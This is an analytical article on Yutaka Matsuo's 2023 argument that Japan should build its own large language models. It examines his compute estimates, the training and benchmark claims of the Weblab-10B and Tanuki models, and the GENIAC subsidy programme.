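# Yutaka Matsuo on Japanese large language models: Weblab-10B, GENIAC and domestic capacity

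## Why Matsuo said Japan should build its own language models

Yutaka Matsuo is a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo and chairs the Japanese government's expert panel on artificial intelligence. From February 2023, less than three months after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, he argued that Japan should build its own large language models and the computing power to train them, while also making wide use of the American ones. He took his doctorate at Tokyo in 2002, worked at the national research institute AIST and became a full professor in 2019, according to his lecture on the engineer's role, *技術者の役割・未来* (Matsuo, 2025). He also became an outside director of SoftBank Group, a technology investor, in 2019, and in 2021 he joined the New Capitalism council, where the government discusses economic policy with outside experts. On 11 May 2023 he chaired the first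 meeting of a new AI Strategy Council, which Prime Minister Fumio Kishida attended, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023).

Two projects soon put the idea into practice. Matsuo's laboratory released a model called Weblab-10B in August 2023, and volunteers built another, Tanuki, in 2024 under GENIAC, an industry ministry programme that subsidises computing power for model developers.

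A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Developers usually measure its size by its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. They measure the training text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in general text, and an algorithm corrects the parameters after each error. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions with good answers. ChatGPT is a GPT model that OpenAI fine-tuned for conversation. A group that builds a model "from scratch" does the pre-training itself, starting from random parameter values. Fine-tuning another group's finished model is cheaper. LLMs are the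 main kind of foundation model, which is a model trained once on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

Compute means the calculation needed to train or run a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and also the chips that supply it, mostly graphics processors (GPUs). Compute dominates the debate because larger models, trained with more data and more calculation, perform better, a pattern researchers call the scaling law. A country that wants a good model therefore has to work out how large a model it can pay for.

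### The memorandum of April 2023

Matsuo developed his position over about ten weeks. In his 17 February talk *AIの進化と日本の戦略*, Matsuo (2023) laid out three national strategies. Japan could develop LLMs itself, encourage companies to build services on foreign models through an API (a paid connection that lets one company's software use another's model), or simply promote use. He thought Japan should at least take the API route, since the market for localised software would be domestic, but he compared the fees to the commission that app makers keep paying Apple. He put the cost of developing something like the existing models at a few tens of billions of yen, though the competition would have moved on by then. Given how large the effects would be, he called that a cheap ticket into the contest, available only for a short time.

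Matsuo (2023) repeated the three options almost word for word in a paper he submitted to the New Capitalism council on 29 March. For comparison, he noted that the British government was putting about 150 billion yen into a large computer for a national model, "BritGPT".

The ticket argument is weak on its own because it covers the cost of entry but not what a late entrant could gain if the leaders keep advancing. Matsuo (2023) tries to address this in the memorandum he gave the same council on 25 April, which is the fullest statement of his case.

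Matsuo argued first that companies, individuals and public offices should all use the foreign services, and that the state should encourage new products built on them. Japan has been slow to digitise, and a tool that takes instructions in plain language might let it skip a stage. He said Japan should also build its own LLMs, but conceded that winning in the short term was "almost impossible", because OpenAI alone was receiving a trillion yen from Microsoft and the leaders were well ahead in people, data and machines.

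Matsuo argued that Japan should enter the field because the technology was still on the rise, would have large effects on society and other industries, and mattered for cybersecurity and economic security, the Japanese term for dependable access to critical goods and technologies. He also expected a commercial benefit. Nobody had yet found the application that would do for LLMs what search and online shopping did for the internet. It might be in medicine or public administration, where Japan has much inefficient work to improve, and having its own model would help Japan look for it.

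Matsuo compared the state of LLMs to that of the car industry when it arose in the United States. Japan could have imported cars then, he wrote, and in short-term economic terms that might have been enough. Instead, Japanese firms built their own cars, poor ones at first, and the factories to make them, and so gained the know-how from which the later industry grew. He saw no need for Japan to choose *fusenpai*, a defeat by not turning up, in LLMs.

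Matsuo also claimed that Japan could follow technology that is one to two years old with a fairly modest investment. GPT-3 would cost much less to make in 2023 than it had in 2020, and Japan could build GPT-3.5 or better if it secured the compute. He compared this approach to running at the very back of the leading group in a marathon. Like runners facing the wind, the companies in front have to search widely among methods and pay for the research that fails, while those behind can develop more efficiently.

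From this he drew three requests to the state:

- **Compute.** An investment of tens of billions of yen or more, in a successor to AIST's public computer ABCI and in other machines around the country, at a time when GPUs were scarce worldwide.
- **Data.** Good Japanese text in a form that developers can train on, from the broadcaster NHK, the National Diet Library and search engines, much as BritGPT was to use the BBC's.
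- **Competition.** Several developers working against one another, with resources ending up where the ability is, but also with ways for companies and engineers to share what they learn.

A month later, Matsuo took the same programme to the AI Strategy Council for its second meeting, on 26 May. In a two-page set of slides, *３つの論点に対する意見*, he asked for a large expansion of both ABCI and private data centres, with a share of the compute kept for universities. He was now more definite about competition, saying that the state should gradually concentrate resources on organisations that had proved they could develop models, and then help them speed up. He also wanted support for separate LLMs in medicine, finance, law, administration and manufacturing.

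On the other page of the slides, Matsuo predicted that models would handle images, operate software and take on tasks lasting days or weeks. He suspected that public training data would soon run short, which would make privately held data more valuable. He left open whether models for particular fields would establish themselves or a single giant LLM would dominate them all. He called the question important for competition and noted that experts disagreed.

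Matsuo was not alone in wanting domestic models. The minutes of the meeting, the Cabinet Office's *第2回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023), record one unnamed member who wanted Japan to build a foundation model to understand how it works inside, and another who pointed to a trade deficit of about three trillion yen in IT services. Takeaki Matsumoto, the communications minister, said that knowledge of generative AI could affect competitiveness in other fields, and that Japan needed basic research capacity to gain it. The know-how argument therefore already had ministerial support, so the agreement between Matsuo's requests and later policy is weak evidence that he caused the policy. He was still chairing the government's AI strategy panel in June 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会（第６回）議事概要* (2026), and a notice from the education and science ministry, MEXT's *AI・半導体WG新設* (2026), lists him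 in a new working group on AI and semiconductors.

### What one month on ABCI means

The memorandum contains one technical estimate. Training GPT-3 takes several hundred "zetta" operations, Matsuo wrote (a zetta is 10²¹), and on ABCI's GPUs it would take about a month. He did not show the working, but it is easy to reconstruct with the standard approximation:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from counting. When the model predicts, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for each token, which makes 2 FLOP. Calculating how to correct the parameters costs about twice as much again. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, uses the same factor. It leaves out the operation called attention, by which the model relates tokens to one another, because this usually adds less than 10 per cent. With 175 billion parameters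 and 300 billion tokens:

6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

That is 315 zettaFLOP, in line with Matsuo's figure. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so finishing in a month requires a steady 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. According to ABCI's published specifications, the machine had two kinds of GPU in 2023, the newer A100 and the older V100. *ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, which was due for full operation in January 2025. The table compares the required speed with the theoretical peak of each at half precision, which is commonly used in AI work.

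| Machine | GPUs | Peak, FLOP per second | Share of peak needed for GPT-3 in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI in 2023, A100 part | 960 | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | about 40% |
| ABCI in 2023, all GPUs | 5,312 | 8.5 × 10¹⁷ | about 14% |
| ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 | 6.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 2% |

His estimate most likely refers to the A100 row, because the V100 machines could exchange data at full speed only within their own rack, which makes them awkward to use for one very large job. Chips never reach their peak speed in training because they have to wait for memory and for each other, and 40 per cent of peak is a realistic rate. The estimate is therefore reasonable, but it assumes that one team has every A100 in a shared public computer for a whole month and that nothing goes wrong. A team with a tenth of those chips would need ten months.

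Matsuo wanted a successor because the old machine, even with no other users, could train only one 2020-era model a month, which is very little for a country. At the same 40 per cent, ABCI 3.0 could train one in about 35 hours. Takano and colleagues say the new machine was built to meet growing demand from industry, universities and government that the old one could not, and they list "sovereign AI", a country's capacity to develop and run AI systems under its own control, among its purposes.

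### Whether following stays cheap

Matsuo was right that older models become affordable. Developers now use about as much compute to train small models as GPT-3 took in 2020. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, applies the same formula to small models that anyone can download. SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters and 11 trillion training tokens, comes to 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Qwen3-1.7B, which is about a hundredth the size of GPT-3 but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, comes to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, more than GPT-3.

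Staying one or two years behind the leaders means spending more every year, because they keep advancing. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks such trends, estimates that training compute at the frontier has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost of training 3.5-fold. A follower that always trains at the scale the leaders reached one year earlier needs a fifth of their present compute, and one that stays two years behind needs a twenty-fifth. Both sides buy chips at today's prices, so the follower spends roughly 80 to 96 per cent less than the leaders, which is a serious argument for following. But its bill still grows 3.5-fold every year, as theirs does, so a follower that spends 10 billion yen in the first year must spend about 430 billion in the fourth.

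The tens of billions of yen Matsuo asked for were worth some hundreds of millions of dollars at the exchange rate of April 2023, which was on the scale of a leading developer's spending that year. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It now spends its 2023 total about every four days, so the sum Matsuo proposed would be a very small part of a leading developer's budget today.

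Public machines have not kept up either. The largest training run in an overview by Epoch AI is that of Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. It took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,600 times as much as GPT-3. Grok 4 is now about a year and a half old, in the middle of Matsuo's range of one to two years, and repeating its training run on ABCI 3.0 at 40 per cent of peak would take more than six years. Japanese companies have their own machines, and the later cases consider whether the country's models stayed within that range of the leaders. But by this arithmetic, a follower's costs can be "modest" only relative to what the leaders spend.

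The marathon comparison is a partial reply. These sums cover only one final training run, while the leading companies also pay for experiments that fail. A follower that copies what worked avoids much of that expense and can often reach the same quality with less compute. But like a runner sheltered from the wind at the back of the leading group, it still has to match the leaders' pace.

There is a second line of defence in the memorandum, and I think it is the better one.

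In March, Matsuo had acknowledged that the leaders would move further ahead while Japan was building its own models. In April he claimed only that the know-how gained from building them would create opportunities later. He never promised that Japan would keep up, and his claim can hold even if Japan falls far behind, provided that what engineers learn from smaller and older models is worth the cost of building them.

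### Whether know-how carries over

The argument depends on how similar LLMs are to cars. A poor car can still find buyers because shipping costs money, roads and incomes differ between countries, and someone who cannot afford the better car may buy the worse one. A manufacturer can therefore earn money while it learns. LLMs, however, are delivered over the internet, and one member reminded the AI Strategy Council that a ChatGPT subscription cost 20 dollars a month in Japan in 2023. A weak domestic model competes with the best in the world from its first day, and often cannot undercut them on price.

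The learning also differs from learning in manufacturing. Some of what a team learns in pre-training should remain useful, such as how to clean Japanese text or keep hundreds of GPUs working together without a breakdown, but particular training methods go out of date within a year or two. The equipment in this "factory" is also imported. Every GPU in the table above comes from the American company Nvidia, so running ABCI teaches Japanese engineers to use such chips, not to make them. However, LLM know-how spreads more easily than manufacturing know-how, because researchers publish many of their methods and people take the rest with them when they change jobs or found companies. This is presumably why Matsuo wanted arrangements for sharing it between competitors.

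A late entrant needs a part of the market where the foreign leader has no great advantage, and Matsuo's papers suggest where he hoped to find it. Hospitals, courts, ministries and factories hold Japanese data that American companies cannot simply collect from the web. If public text runs short, as he expected, this data becomes more valuable, and a domestic developer with access to it could sell a model that does better in its field despite being worse in general. This works only if models for particular fields can compete with a single giant one. He reported that experts were divided on this, so the car comparison depends on a question that he treated as open a month after making the comparison.

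In April 2023, Matsuo named cybersecurity and economic security among his reasons. The security argument does not depend on commercial success, because a government may pay for a model it controls even when a better one is for sale abroad. Its orders would also give domestic developers the protected start that cheap cars once had. Matsuo did not specify how good a domestic model would have to be to meet these security needs.

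## Weblab-10B, the university model of August 2023

On 18 August 2023, less than four months after the April memorandum, Matsuo's laboratory released Weblab-10B, a Japanese-English model with 10 billion parameters. The laboratory gave three aims in its press release, *100億パラメータサイズ・日英2ヶ国語対応の大規模言語モデル“Weblab-10B”を公開* (2023). It wanted to speed up its own AI research, which it expected to move from text to images and to the control of software and robots. It also wanted to use what it learned in its courses, because Japan needed people who understood the technology. Finally, it planned to build larger Japanese models that could compete internationally, and it invited people to apply to help develop them. Most of these aims apply the memorandum's argument about know-how to a single laboratory.

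### Design and training

The model is a transformer, the standard kind of network for LLMs, which passes each token through a stack of layers. Kojima (2023), in *weblab-10b*, the description published with the model, gives it 36 layers and a width of 4,864, meaning that 4,864 numbers represent each token inside the network. These two figures nearly fix the size. In this design, called GPT-NeoX, each layer holds four square grids of parameters for attention, with the width as their side. A further step, which processes each token separately, uses two grids four times as large. That makes 12 squares per layer:

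12 × layers × width² = 12 × 36 × 4,864² ≈ 10.2 billion parameters

The vocabulary entries add slightly to the parameter count. The training code is based on code from EleutherAI, an open research group, so "from scratch" describes only the parameters.

The laboratory trained the model on about 600 billion tokens from The Pile, a large English collection, and the Japanese part of mC4, a multilingual collection of web pages. It added English because it could not collect enough Japanese text. Fujii, Nakamura and colleagues (2024), in *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation*, estimate that there are about nine times as many English web pages as Japanese ones. The laboratory also hoped for transfer between languages. The same parameters process both, so a skill learned from English text, such as finding the answer to a question in a passage, may also work in Japanese.

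Training Weblab-10B took about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP by the formula used for GPT-3, roughly a ninth of GPT-3's total. It was trained on twice as much text as GPT-3 but has a seventeenth of the parameters. The A100 chips in ABCI could have done the work in three and a half days at 40 per cent of peak speed. Weblab-10B was a much smaller project than the GPT-3.5-class model Matsuo had in mind in April.

### What the tests measured

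After pre-training, the laboratory fine-tuned the model on five sets of instructions and answers, four in English and one a Japanese translation of one of those four. It tested both versions on four tasks from JGLUE, a set of Japanese language-understanding tests, with two or three worked examples in each prompt. The average score rose from 66.38 before fine-tuning to 78.78 after it. Since so little of the fine-tuning data was Japanese, the laboratory took the rise as confirmation of transfer from English to Japanese.

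Nine days after the release, the laboratory ran a wider test that it called "JGLUE 8-task", although the four added tasks come from other collections. The scores on the original four tasks changed slightly because the laboratory had edited a settings file to avoid errors.

| Test | Task | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| JCommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice questions on common sense | 66.58 | 74.62 |
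| JNLI | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 53.74 | 66.56 |
| MARC-ja | Telling good product reviews from bad | 82.07 | 95.49 |
| JSQuAD | Finding an answer in a passage | 62.94 | 78.34 |
| JAQKET | Quiz questions | 56.19 | 63.32 |
| XL-Sum | Summarising news | 10.03 | 20.57 |
| XWinograd | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 71.95 | 71.95 |
| MGSM | Arithmetic word problems | 2.40 | 2.00 |
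| **Average** | | **50.74** | **59.11** |

The gain averages 12.4 points on the JGLUE tasks but only 4.3 on the other four. On MGSM, the model solved six of the 250 problems before fine-tuning and five afterwards, even though one of the English fine-tuning sets consisted of step-by-step reasoning.

Some transfer probably took place, but the test cannot show how much. The laboratory noted that one English set, Flan 2021, contains classification and reading tasks similar in form to JGLUE's. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the model to answer this type of question more than it improved its grasp of Japanese. That would still be transfer from English, but of a narrower kind. The Japanese instructions may also account for part of the gain. To separate these effects, the laboratory would have had to fine-tune one copy on the English sets alone and another on the Japanese set alone, but it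 reported only scores before and after fine-tuning on the whole mixture.

Sugimoto writes in *Exploring Open Large Language Models for the Japanese Language* that the software the laboratory used scores models by the probability they assign to each possible answer, which is easier than making them write the answer out. The team behind Swallow, a later Japanese model, left tests like JNLI out of its Japanese-language paper of March 2024, because models tend to favour one label and score well if that label is common among the correct answers. Weblab-10B's gain on the original JGLUE run is still 12.7 points without JNLI, so this flaw does not explain the gain.

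*Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (Saito, Mizuki and colleagues, 2024) supports the laboratory's general idea with better evidence. It tested 35 models on 19 Japanese and English tests. Models that did well in English at school and university subjects, arithmetic or programming also did well at the same tasks in Japanese, with correlations of 0.91, 0.94 and 0.98. Knowledge about Japan and translation into Japanese instead improved with the compute spent on Japanese text. English text can thus make up for a shortage of Japanese text in reasoning, but hardly in facts about Japan. These are correlations across finished models, but they cover many more designs than one laboratory's before-and-after comparison. They also suggest that Weblab-10B's arithmetic score reflects how little skill in English arithmetic the model had to transfer.

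### The claim to be the best

The laboratory described Weblab-10B as at the highest level among public Japanese models as of 16 August 2023. The English version, Matsuo Lab's *Release of Weblab-10B* (2023), went further and called it the "most advanced". The claim applied only to the four-task average. The laboratory tested its own model and copied the other scores from a public table kept by Stability AI, a London company with a Japanese branch. Copying scores is risky because small changes in prompt wording can shift them, and the table did not use the same wording throughout.

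Weblab-10B's lead was too large for the resemblance between its fine-tuning and the test to matter much. It scored 66.38 even before that fine-tuning. In an undated and apparently earlier copy of the table, rioyokotalab's *JP Language Model Evaluation Harness*, the best Japanese model scored 59.63 and Meta's LLaMA-65B, over six times the size of Weblab-10B, scored 59.46.

That copy leaves out Weblab-10B's closest rival, a 7-billion-parameter model from Stability AI. About a week before the laboratory's release, Stability AI had claimed the same distinction for its model in *Japanese StableLM, Marking Entry into International Language Model Market*. The fine-tuned version averaged 54.71 on eight tasks. If these were the same eight, as the shared software suggests, Weblab-10B scored 4.4 points higher with fine-tuning and 4 points lower without it. The laboratory's claim was probably true on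 the tests of the day, but it meant being first among a handful of small models, and second-place Stability AI had used a similar amount of compute.

### The licence and the correction

Weblab-10B's licence, CC BY-NC 4.0, lets anyone download and modify the model for non-commercial purposes. The first press release called it "open source". The Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit, maintains a definition that requires open-source licences to allow commercial use, and advocates of that definition objected at once. Sado (2023), in *Cases that forced the AI industry to recognize the misuse*, recalls considering legal action on behalf of Open Source Group Japan. Within days, the laboratory issued a corrected release with a note that the model did not meet the definition. The English translation still has "open-source" in its notes.

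Matsuo wanted companies to look for the valuable applications, but the restriction prevented them from building products on this model. Stability AI allowed commercial use of its base model, the version without fine-tuning. The laboratory said only that it would consider a commercial model later. By August 2026, the fine-tuned Weblab-10B had 56 downloads a month, according to its page, Matsuo Lab's *weblab-10b-instruction-sft*. The model was mainly useful as experience, and Matsuo Lab (2024) named it as the groundwork for Tanuki.

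### Training from scratch or adapting a foreign model

In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2, an American model that companies could use commercially under certain conditions. This made another approach, continual pre-training, attractive. A team continues training a finished model on text in another language, so that the model keeps most of what it has learned and adds to it.

ELYZA, a company that came out of Matsuo's laboratory, took this route in the same month that the laboratory released Weblab-10B. Fukuda, in *Explanation of Japanese LLM "ELYZA-japanese-Llama-2-7b" released by ELYZA (Pretraining)*, translates the company's account. Its engineers doubted that a model trained only on Japanese could match one trained on Llama 2's 2 trillion tokens, of which about 0.1 per cent were Japanese. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on another 18 billion Japanese tokens. ABCI's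 A100 chips were not available that August, so they used 256 of the older V100s, and the training took only 1 to 1.5 days.

Tokyo Institute of Technology released Swallow, which adapts Llama 2 in three sizes, on 19 December 2023, according to Okazaki Laboratory's *Large Language Model Released* (2023). ELYZA released its 13-billion-parameter version eight days later, according to the dates on its page. It had released an earlier adaptation in August, the same month as Weblab-10B.

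The table shows what each project spent in Japan. The Swallow figures are the team's own, and the other two come from the formula.

| Model | Starting point | Tokens added | Compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weblab-10B | Random values | 600 billion | 3.7 × 10²² |
| ELYZA 7B | Llama 2 | 18 billion | 7.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Swallow 7B | Llama 2 | 100 billion | 5.0 × 10²¹ |
| Swallow 13B | Llama 2 | 100 billion | 9.4 × 10²¹ |
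| Swallow 70B | Llama 2 | 100 billion | 5.0 × 10²² |

Tokyo Tech used about a third more compute than Weblab-10B required and obtained a model seven times as large, because it started from Meta's already trained Llama 2 70B. By the same formula, Meta's original training took some 17 times as much compute as Tokyo Tech added.

Fujii and colleagues did not test Weblab-10B, but their results favoured adaptation over training from scratch. Three other Japanese models trained from scratch averaged 28.9 to 31.0 on Japanese tasks, while Swallow reached 39.4 with 7 billion parameters and 46.3 with 13 billion. Llama 2 13B scored 39.6 without any adaptation, which is more awkward for the case for domestic models. On Japanese arithmetic, the unadapted 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved 7.6 per cent of the problems that Weblab-10B had failed to solve, though it was given four worked examples in the prompt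 and the laboratory had used five.

Developers then shifted from training models from scratch to adapting existing ones. Sugimoto's selection of 18 Japanese base models, which runs to April 2024, includes six trained from scratch, all released between August and November 2023. Every 2024 model in the selection is an adaptation.

Adaptation also has drawbacks. Swallow lost 2 to 5 points on English tasks, although the team had kept 10 per cent English in the training text to limit forgetting. ELYZA also tried mixing in English, but dropped it when English words appeared in Japanese answers. In the Swallow team's tests, ELYZA's 13-billion-parameter model scored slightly below the original Llama 2. The choice of foreign model also matters greatly. A Japanese adaptation of Qwen-14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, averaged 51.5, well above Swallow 13B. Swallow has since moved to Alibaba's Qwen3,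 with mixed results. On Japanese versions of planning and optimisation problems, *JOR-Bench* (2026) puts the 32-billion-parameter Swallow 25.6 points ahead of Qwen3 on one set but 7.4 behind on average.

*Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (Takase and Honda, 2026) makes the best recent argument for training from scratch. It finds that scores on knowledge of Japan rise with the logarithm of the compute used on Japanese text, at about the same rate whether a model is trained from scratch or adapted from an existing one. Adaptation therefore doesn't reduce the compute needed to learn about Japan. Sarashina2.2-3B, a small model that saw much Japanese in pre-training, beats the ten times larger Qwen2.5-32B on two of the paper's three tests of this knowledge, though it is far behind on general academic questions. The fit is loose, and Takase and Honda had to estimate how much Japanese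 text each model was trained on. They conclude that adaptation has no cost advantage, which is right for knowledge of Japan but too strong for a team's whole budget, because a team that adapts an existing model doesn't have to pay to train its general ability.

What engineers learn is harder to compare. Those who adapt an existing model cannot change its design, so they get no practice in choosing one or in training a model from random values. But they still gain much of the know-how Matsuo wanted. The Swallow team had to clean a huge Japanese web collection and add 11,176 Japanese entries to Llama 2's vocabulary, which cut the number of tokens in Japanese text by 56 per cent. The largest version did not fit in one chip's memory, so to train it they had to divide each copy among 64 chips and run four copies side by side. They probably learned more about handling large models than the builders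 of Weblab-10B did. The Swallow team too saw adaptation partly as preparation, and hoped to use what they learned to train good Japanese models from scratch.

Matsuo's laboratory now both adapts foreign models and designs its own. Matsuo-Iwasawa Lab's *東京大学 松尾・岩澤研究室、医療業務支援向け日本語LLMおよび安全性検証ツール群を公開* (2026) describes five medical models that the laboratory released in July 2026. Four are adapted from American and Chinese models, and companies may use them commercially. The laboratory designed the fifth, AscleLM-1-10B, from scratch and released it for research, to build up know-how for future Japanese foundation models.

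## Tanuki, the open-participation model built under GENIAC

A year after Weblab-10B, Matsuo's laboratory released Tanuki, a larger model that volunteers had built using state-funded computing power. Tanuki is a better test than Weblab-10B of Matsuo's April 2023 claims that Japan could build a model as good as GPT-3.5 if it secured the compute, and that know-how would come from building models.

### What GENIAC pays for

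Japan's industry ministry, METI, launched GENIAC on 2 February 2024 with NEDO, its funding agency for industrial research. The programme was meant to help companies and others secure compute for foundation models and to encourage them to work together, according to METI's *GENIAC to be Launched as a Project for Enhancing Japan's Capability* (2024). MLex's *Japanese AI startups chosen by METI to develop domestic generative AI* (2024) reports that the ministry chose five startups and two research institutions, including the University of Tokyo, for the first cycle. The aid totalled 8.4 billion yen, an average of 1.2 billion per recipient, and made the compute virtually free to use, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide 8.4 B. Yen in Aid for Generative AI Development* (2024).

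According to a METI presentation of November 2025, the first cycle ran from 15 February to 15 August 2024 and covered only the use of Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. It was meant to build up developers' basic strength. In the two later cycles, recipients could choose any provider and also claim for preparing data, but small companies had to pay a third of the costs, and the ministry looked for models with a specific use, such as self-driving or drug discovery. By then GENIAC had supported 53 projects. It also funds schemes to share industrial data and runs events where developers meet each other and potential customers.

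GENIAC, a programme for domestic AI, began by renting American computers because Japan had little computing capacity of its own to offer. In 2024 slides, 杉之尾, a METI official, called the country's AI compute overwhelmingly insufficient, with ABCI still its largest machine. The same supplementary budget set aside 156.6 billion yen to build machines in Japan and 29 billion to speed up AI development. In May 2024, Matsuo, whose laboratory was by then receiving GENIAC support, said Japan had "kept playing the best move" over the past year and listed GENIAC as an example.

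### Seven teams and one winner

The University of Tokyo project ran from April to August 2024. According to NEDO's summary, it was to produce models of about 10 billion parameters, then a larger "8×8B" model, and to publish them with the code, data and working methods.

Most of the people who built Tanuki came from an online course on LLMs that the laboratory started in August 2023. More than 2,000 people enrolled and about 700 completed it. Some 200 participants formed seven teams, each of which built its own model. An open call brought in others, so students worked alongside researchers and company engineers. Kan Hatakeyama's team won and went on to build the larger model. Members voted on the name Tanuki, the Japanese raccoon dog, after a search for a familiar animal that sounded Japanese.

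This arrangement resembles the mix of competition and sharing that Matsuo had asked the state for in 2023. The laboratory released every team's models and code. Tanuki's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use, unlike Weblab-10B's. Participants described their methods in blog posts and videos, including what had not worked. Hatakeyama also presented the project to LLM-jp, a research group that develops its own Japanese models, according to LLM-jp's *Resources*.

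Some of the know-how reached manufacturers. Matsuo is the last author of the project's conference paper, *Development of a Large Language Model Emphasizing Japanese Dialogue and Text Generation* (Nishizawa, Hatakeyama and colleagues, 2025), but its first author works for Panasonic and another works for Denso, a maker of car parts. According to the paper, the primary goal was to foster domestic expertise. Nobody appears to have followed up what the 200 participants did with their experience, so the publications and the authors' employers are the main evidence that the know-how spread.

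### Eight copies of one model

The team first trained Tanuki-8B, a dense model with 7.5 billion parameters, on about 1.3 trillion tokens of text, roughly three-fifths Japanese and the rest English. It then turned this model into Tanuki-8×8B, a mixture of experts.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several versions of the feed-forward step that follows attention. These versions are called experts, and a small network called the router chooses a few of them for each token. The model can therefore have many more parameters without doing much more calculation per token, although the computer still has to keep them all in memory.

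The name suggests 64 billion parameters, but the team copied only the feed-forward steps and let the copies share everything else. The published sizes are enough to work out the split. If the shared part has *s* billion parameters and one set of feed-forward steps has *f* billion, then:

s + f = 7.5 (the original model)

s + 8f = 47 (the mixture)

This gives *f* ≈ 5.6 and *s* ≈ 1.9. The team reports 13 billion active parameters per token, which matches *s* + 2*f* ≈ 13.1, so the router must send each token to two of the eight experts.

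Mixtral-8x7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI, also works this way. In *TanukiモデルのAWQ、GPTQ、GGUF量子化について*, one of the project's working notes, Arata describes the two designs as identical except for three lines of code in the router. The router gives each expert a score. Tanuki subtracts the average of the eight scores and divides by their standard deviation before turning them into weights. This keeps the scores a fixed distance apart on average, which helps early in training, when the copies hardly differ and give the router little basis for choosing among them. The change made the model harder to use because common software for running models on home computers treated Tanuki as Mixtral, which lowered its score on a conversation test by about half a point out of 10. Arata could not fully fix this and asked readers for help.

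Upcycling means building a mixture-of-experts model from copies of a finished model. In *Drop-Upcycling*, Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025) found that an upcycled model starts well but then improves more slowly than one trained from random values, and ends up worse if training goes on long enough. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, add that models which have already had a lot of training are harder to upcycle. Tanuki-8B was such a model, with about 170 training tokens per parameter, against 60 for Weblab-10B and fewer than 2 for GPT-3. But the Tanuki team's subsidised compute ended after six months, so it could not have trained long enough for a model started from random values to overtake an upcycled one.

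The slides for the conference talk give 1.7 trillion training tokens for the larger model. This probably includes the 1.3 trillion that the original had already seen, which leaves 400 billion for the mixture. By the usual formula, counting only active parameters, the two stages come to:

6 × (7.5 × 10⁹) × (1.3 × 10¹²) + 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (0.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 9 × 10²² FLOP

That is about two and a half times what Weblab-10B took and less than a third of GPT-3's total. It excludes the six losing teams' models.

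### Text written by other models

The team wanted a model that could hold a conversation, and web pages are poor training data for this. An encyclopedia article about Panasonic looks nothing like a user's request for advice on selling to Panasonic, so a model may have learned the facts in the article and still be unable to produce them when someone asks.

The team therefore had existing models rewrite human texts. One article might become a summary, a set of questions and answers, a letter, an interview, a news report or a story, all with the same information. Models told only to write something random tend to repeat themselves, so for other data the team told them to answer as a person with a particular job and character, and combined many jobs, characters and tasks. In all, 220 billion tokens, about an eighth of the training text, were synthetic, and the team used most of them towards the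 end of pre-training.

Scores on the conversation test rose sharply after the team added synthetic text to the training data. It is plausible that the synthetic text helped, since much of it consisted of questions and answers, as does the test. The size of the effect is uncertain because the team did not report a comparison run that continued training on ordinary text for the same number of tokens.

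After pre-training, the team used only synthetic data. It fine-tuned both models on about 140,000 examples and then applied direct preference optimisation. In this method, the model writes two answers to a question, a judge picks the better one, and training makes answers like it more probable. Here the judge was another LLM.

Some of the text was wrong. One published example is a puzzle about three shops that asks how many apples shop B sells, given that it sells one more apple than bananas. The puzzle never states how many bananas shop B sells, so the answer uses shop C's five bananas instead and arrives at six apples. Training on such examples teaches a model to imitate the style of careful reasoning without reasoning carefully.

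### How domestic the model was

Tanuki was "from scratch" in the usual sense, because the first model started from random parameter values and the larger one was built from it. But five existing models generated the synthetic text, and only one, CyberAgent's Calm3-22B, was Japanese. Microsoft made three of the others, Phi-3 and two sizes of WizardLM-2, and Nvidia made the largest, Nemotron-4-340B.

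The compute was also foreign. GENIAC's first cycle paid only for two American clouds, and the project used Google's, according to press reports. The training software was Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which is written for Nvidia's chips, so the project almost certainly used those chips too. The people, the selection of the data and the ownership of the result were Japanese. These matter most for Matsuo's argument about know-how, but a government that feared losing access to American services could not repeat the project without them.

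The synthetic text also changes the meaning of Matsuo's marathon comparison. He had expected followers to save money by copying methods that worked. Tanuki's builders could also use the leaders' models to generate training data, which may save more, but only as long as the owners of those models allow it.

### Automatic tests

The University of Tokyo's August press release, *東京大学松尾・岩澤研究室 GENIAC プロジェクトにおいて、大規模言語モデル「Tanuki-8×8B」を開発・公開* (2024), reports two automatic tests. One, Nejumi Leaderboard 3, combines many tasks, including knowledge and safety, into a score between 0 and 1. Tanuki-8×8B scored 0.57 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.58. The team measured its own models and took the other scores from the public leaderboard.

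Japanese MT-Bench tests conversation and writing with 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in fields such as role play, mathematics and programming. GPT-4 marks the answers out of 10. Tanuki scored about 7, as did GPT-3.5 Turbo and Calm3-22B. According to the release, the same model's score can rise or fall by 0.1 to 0.2 points from one run to the next.

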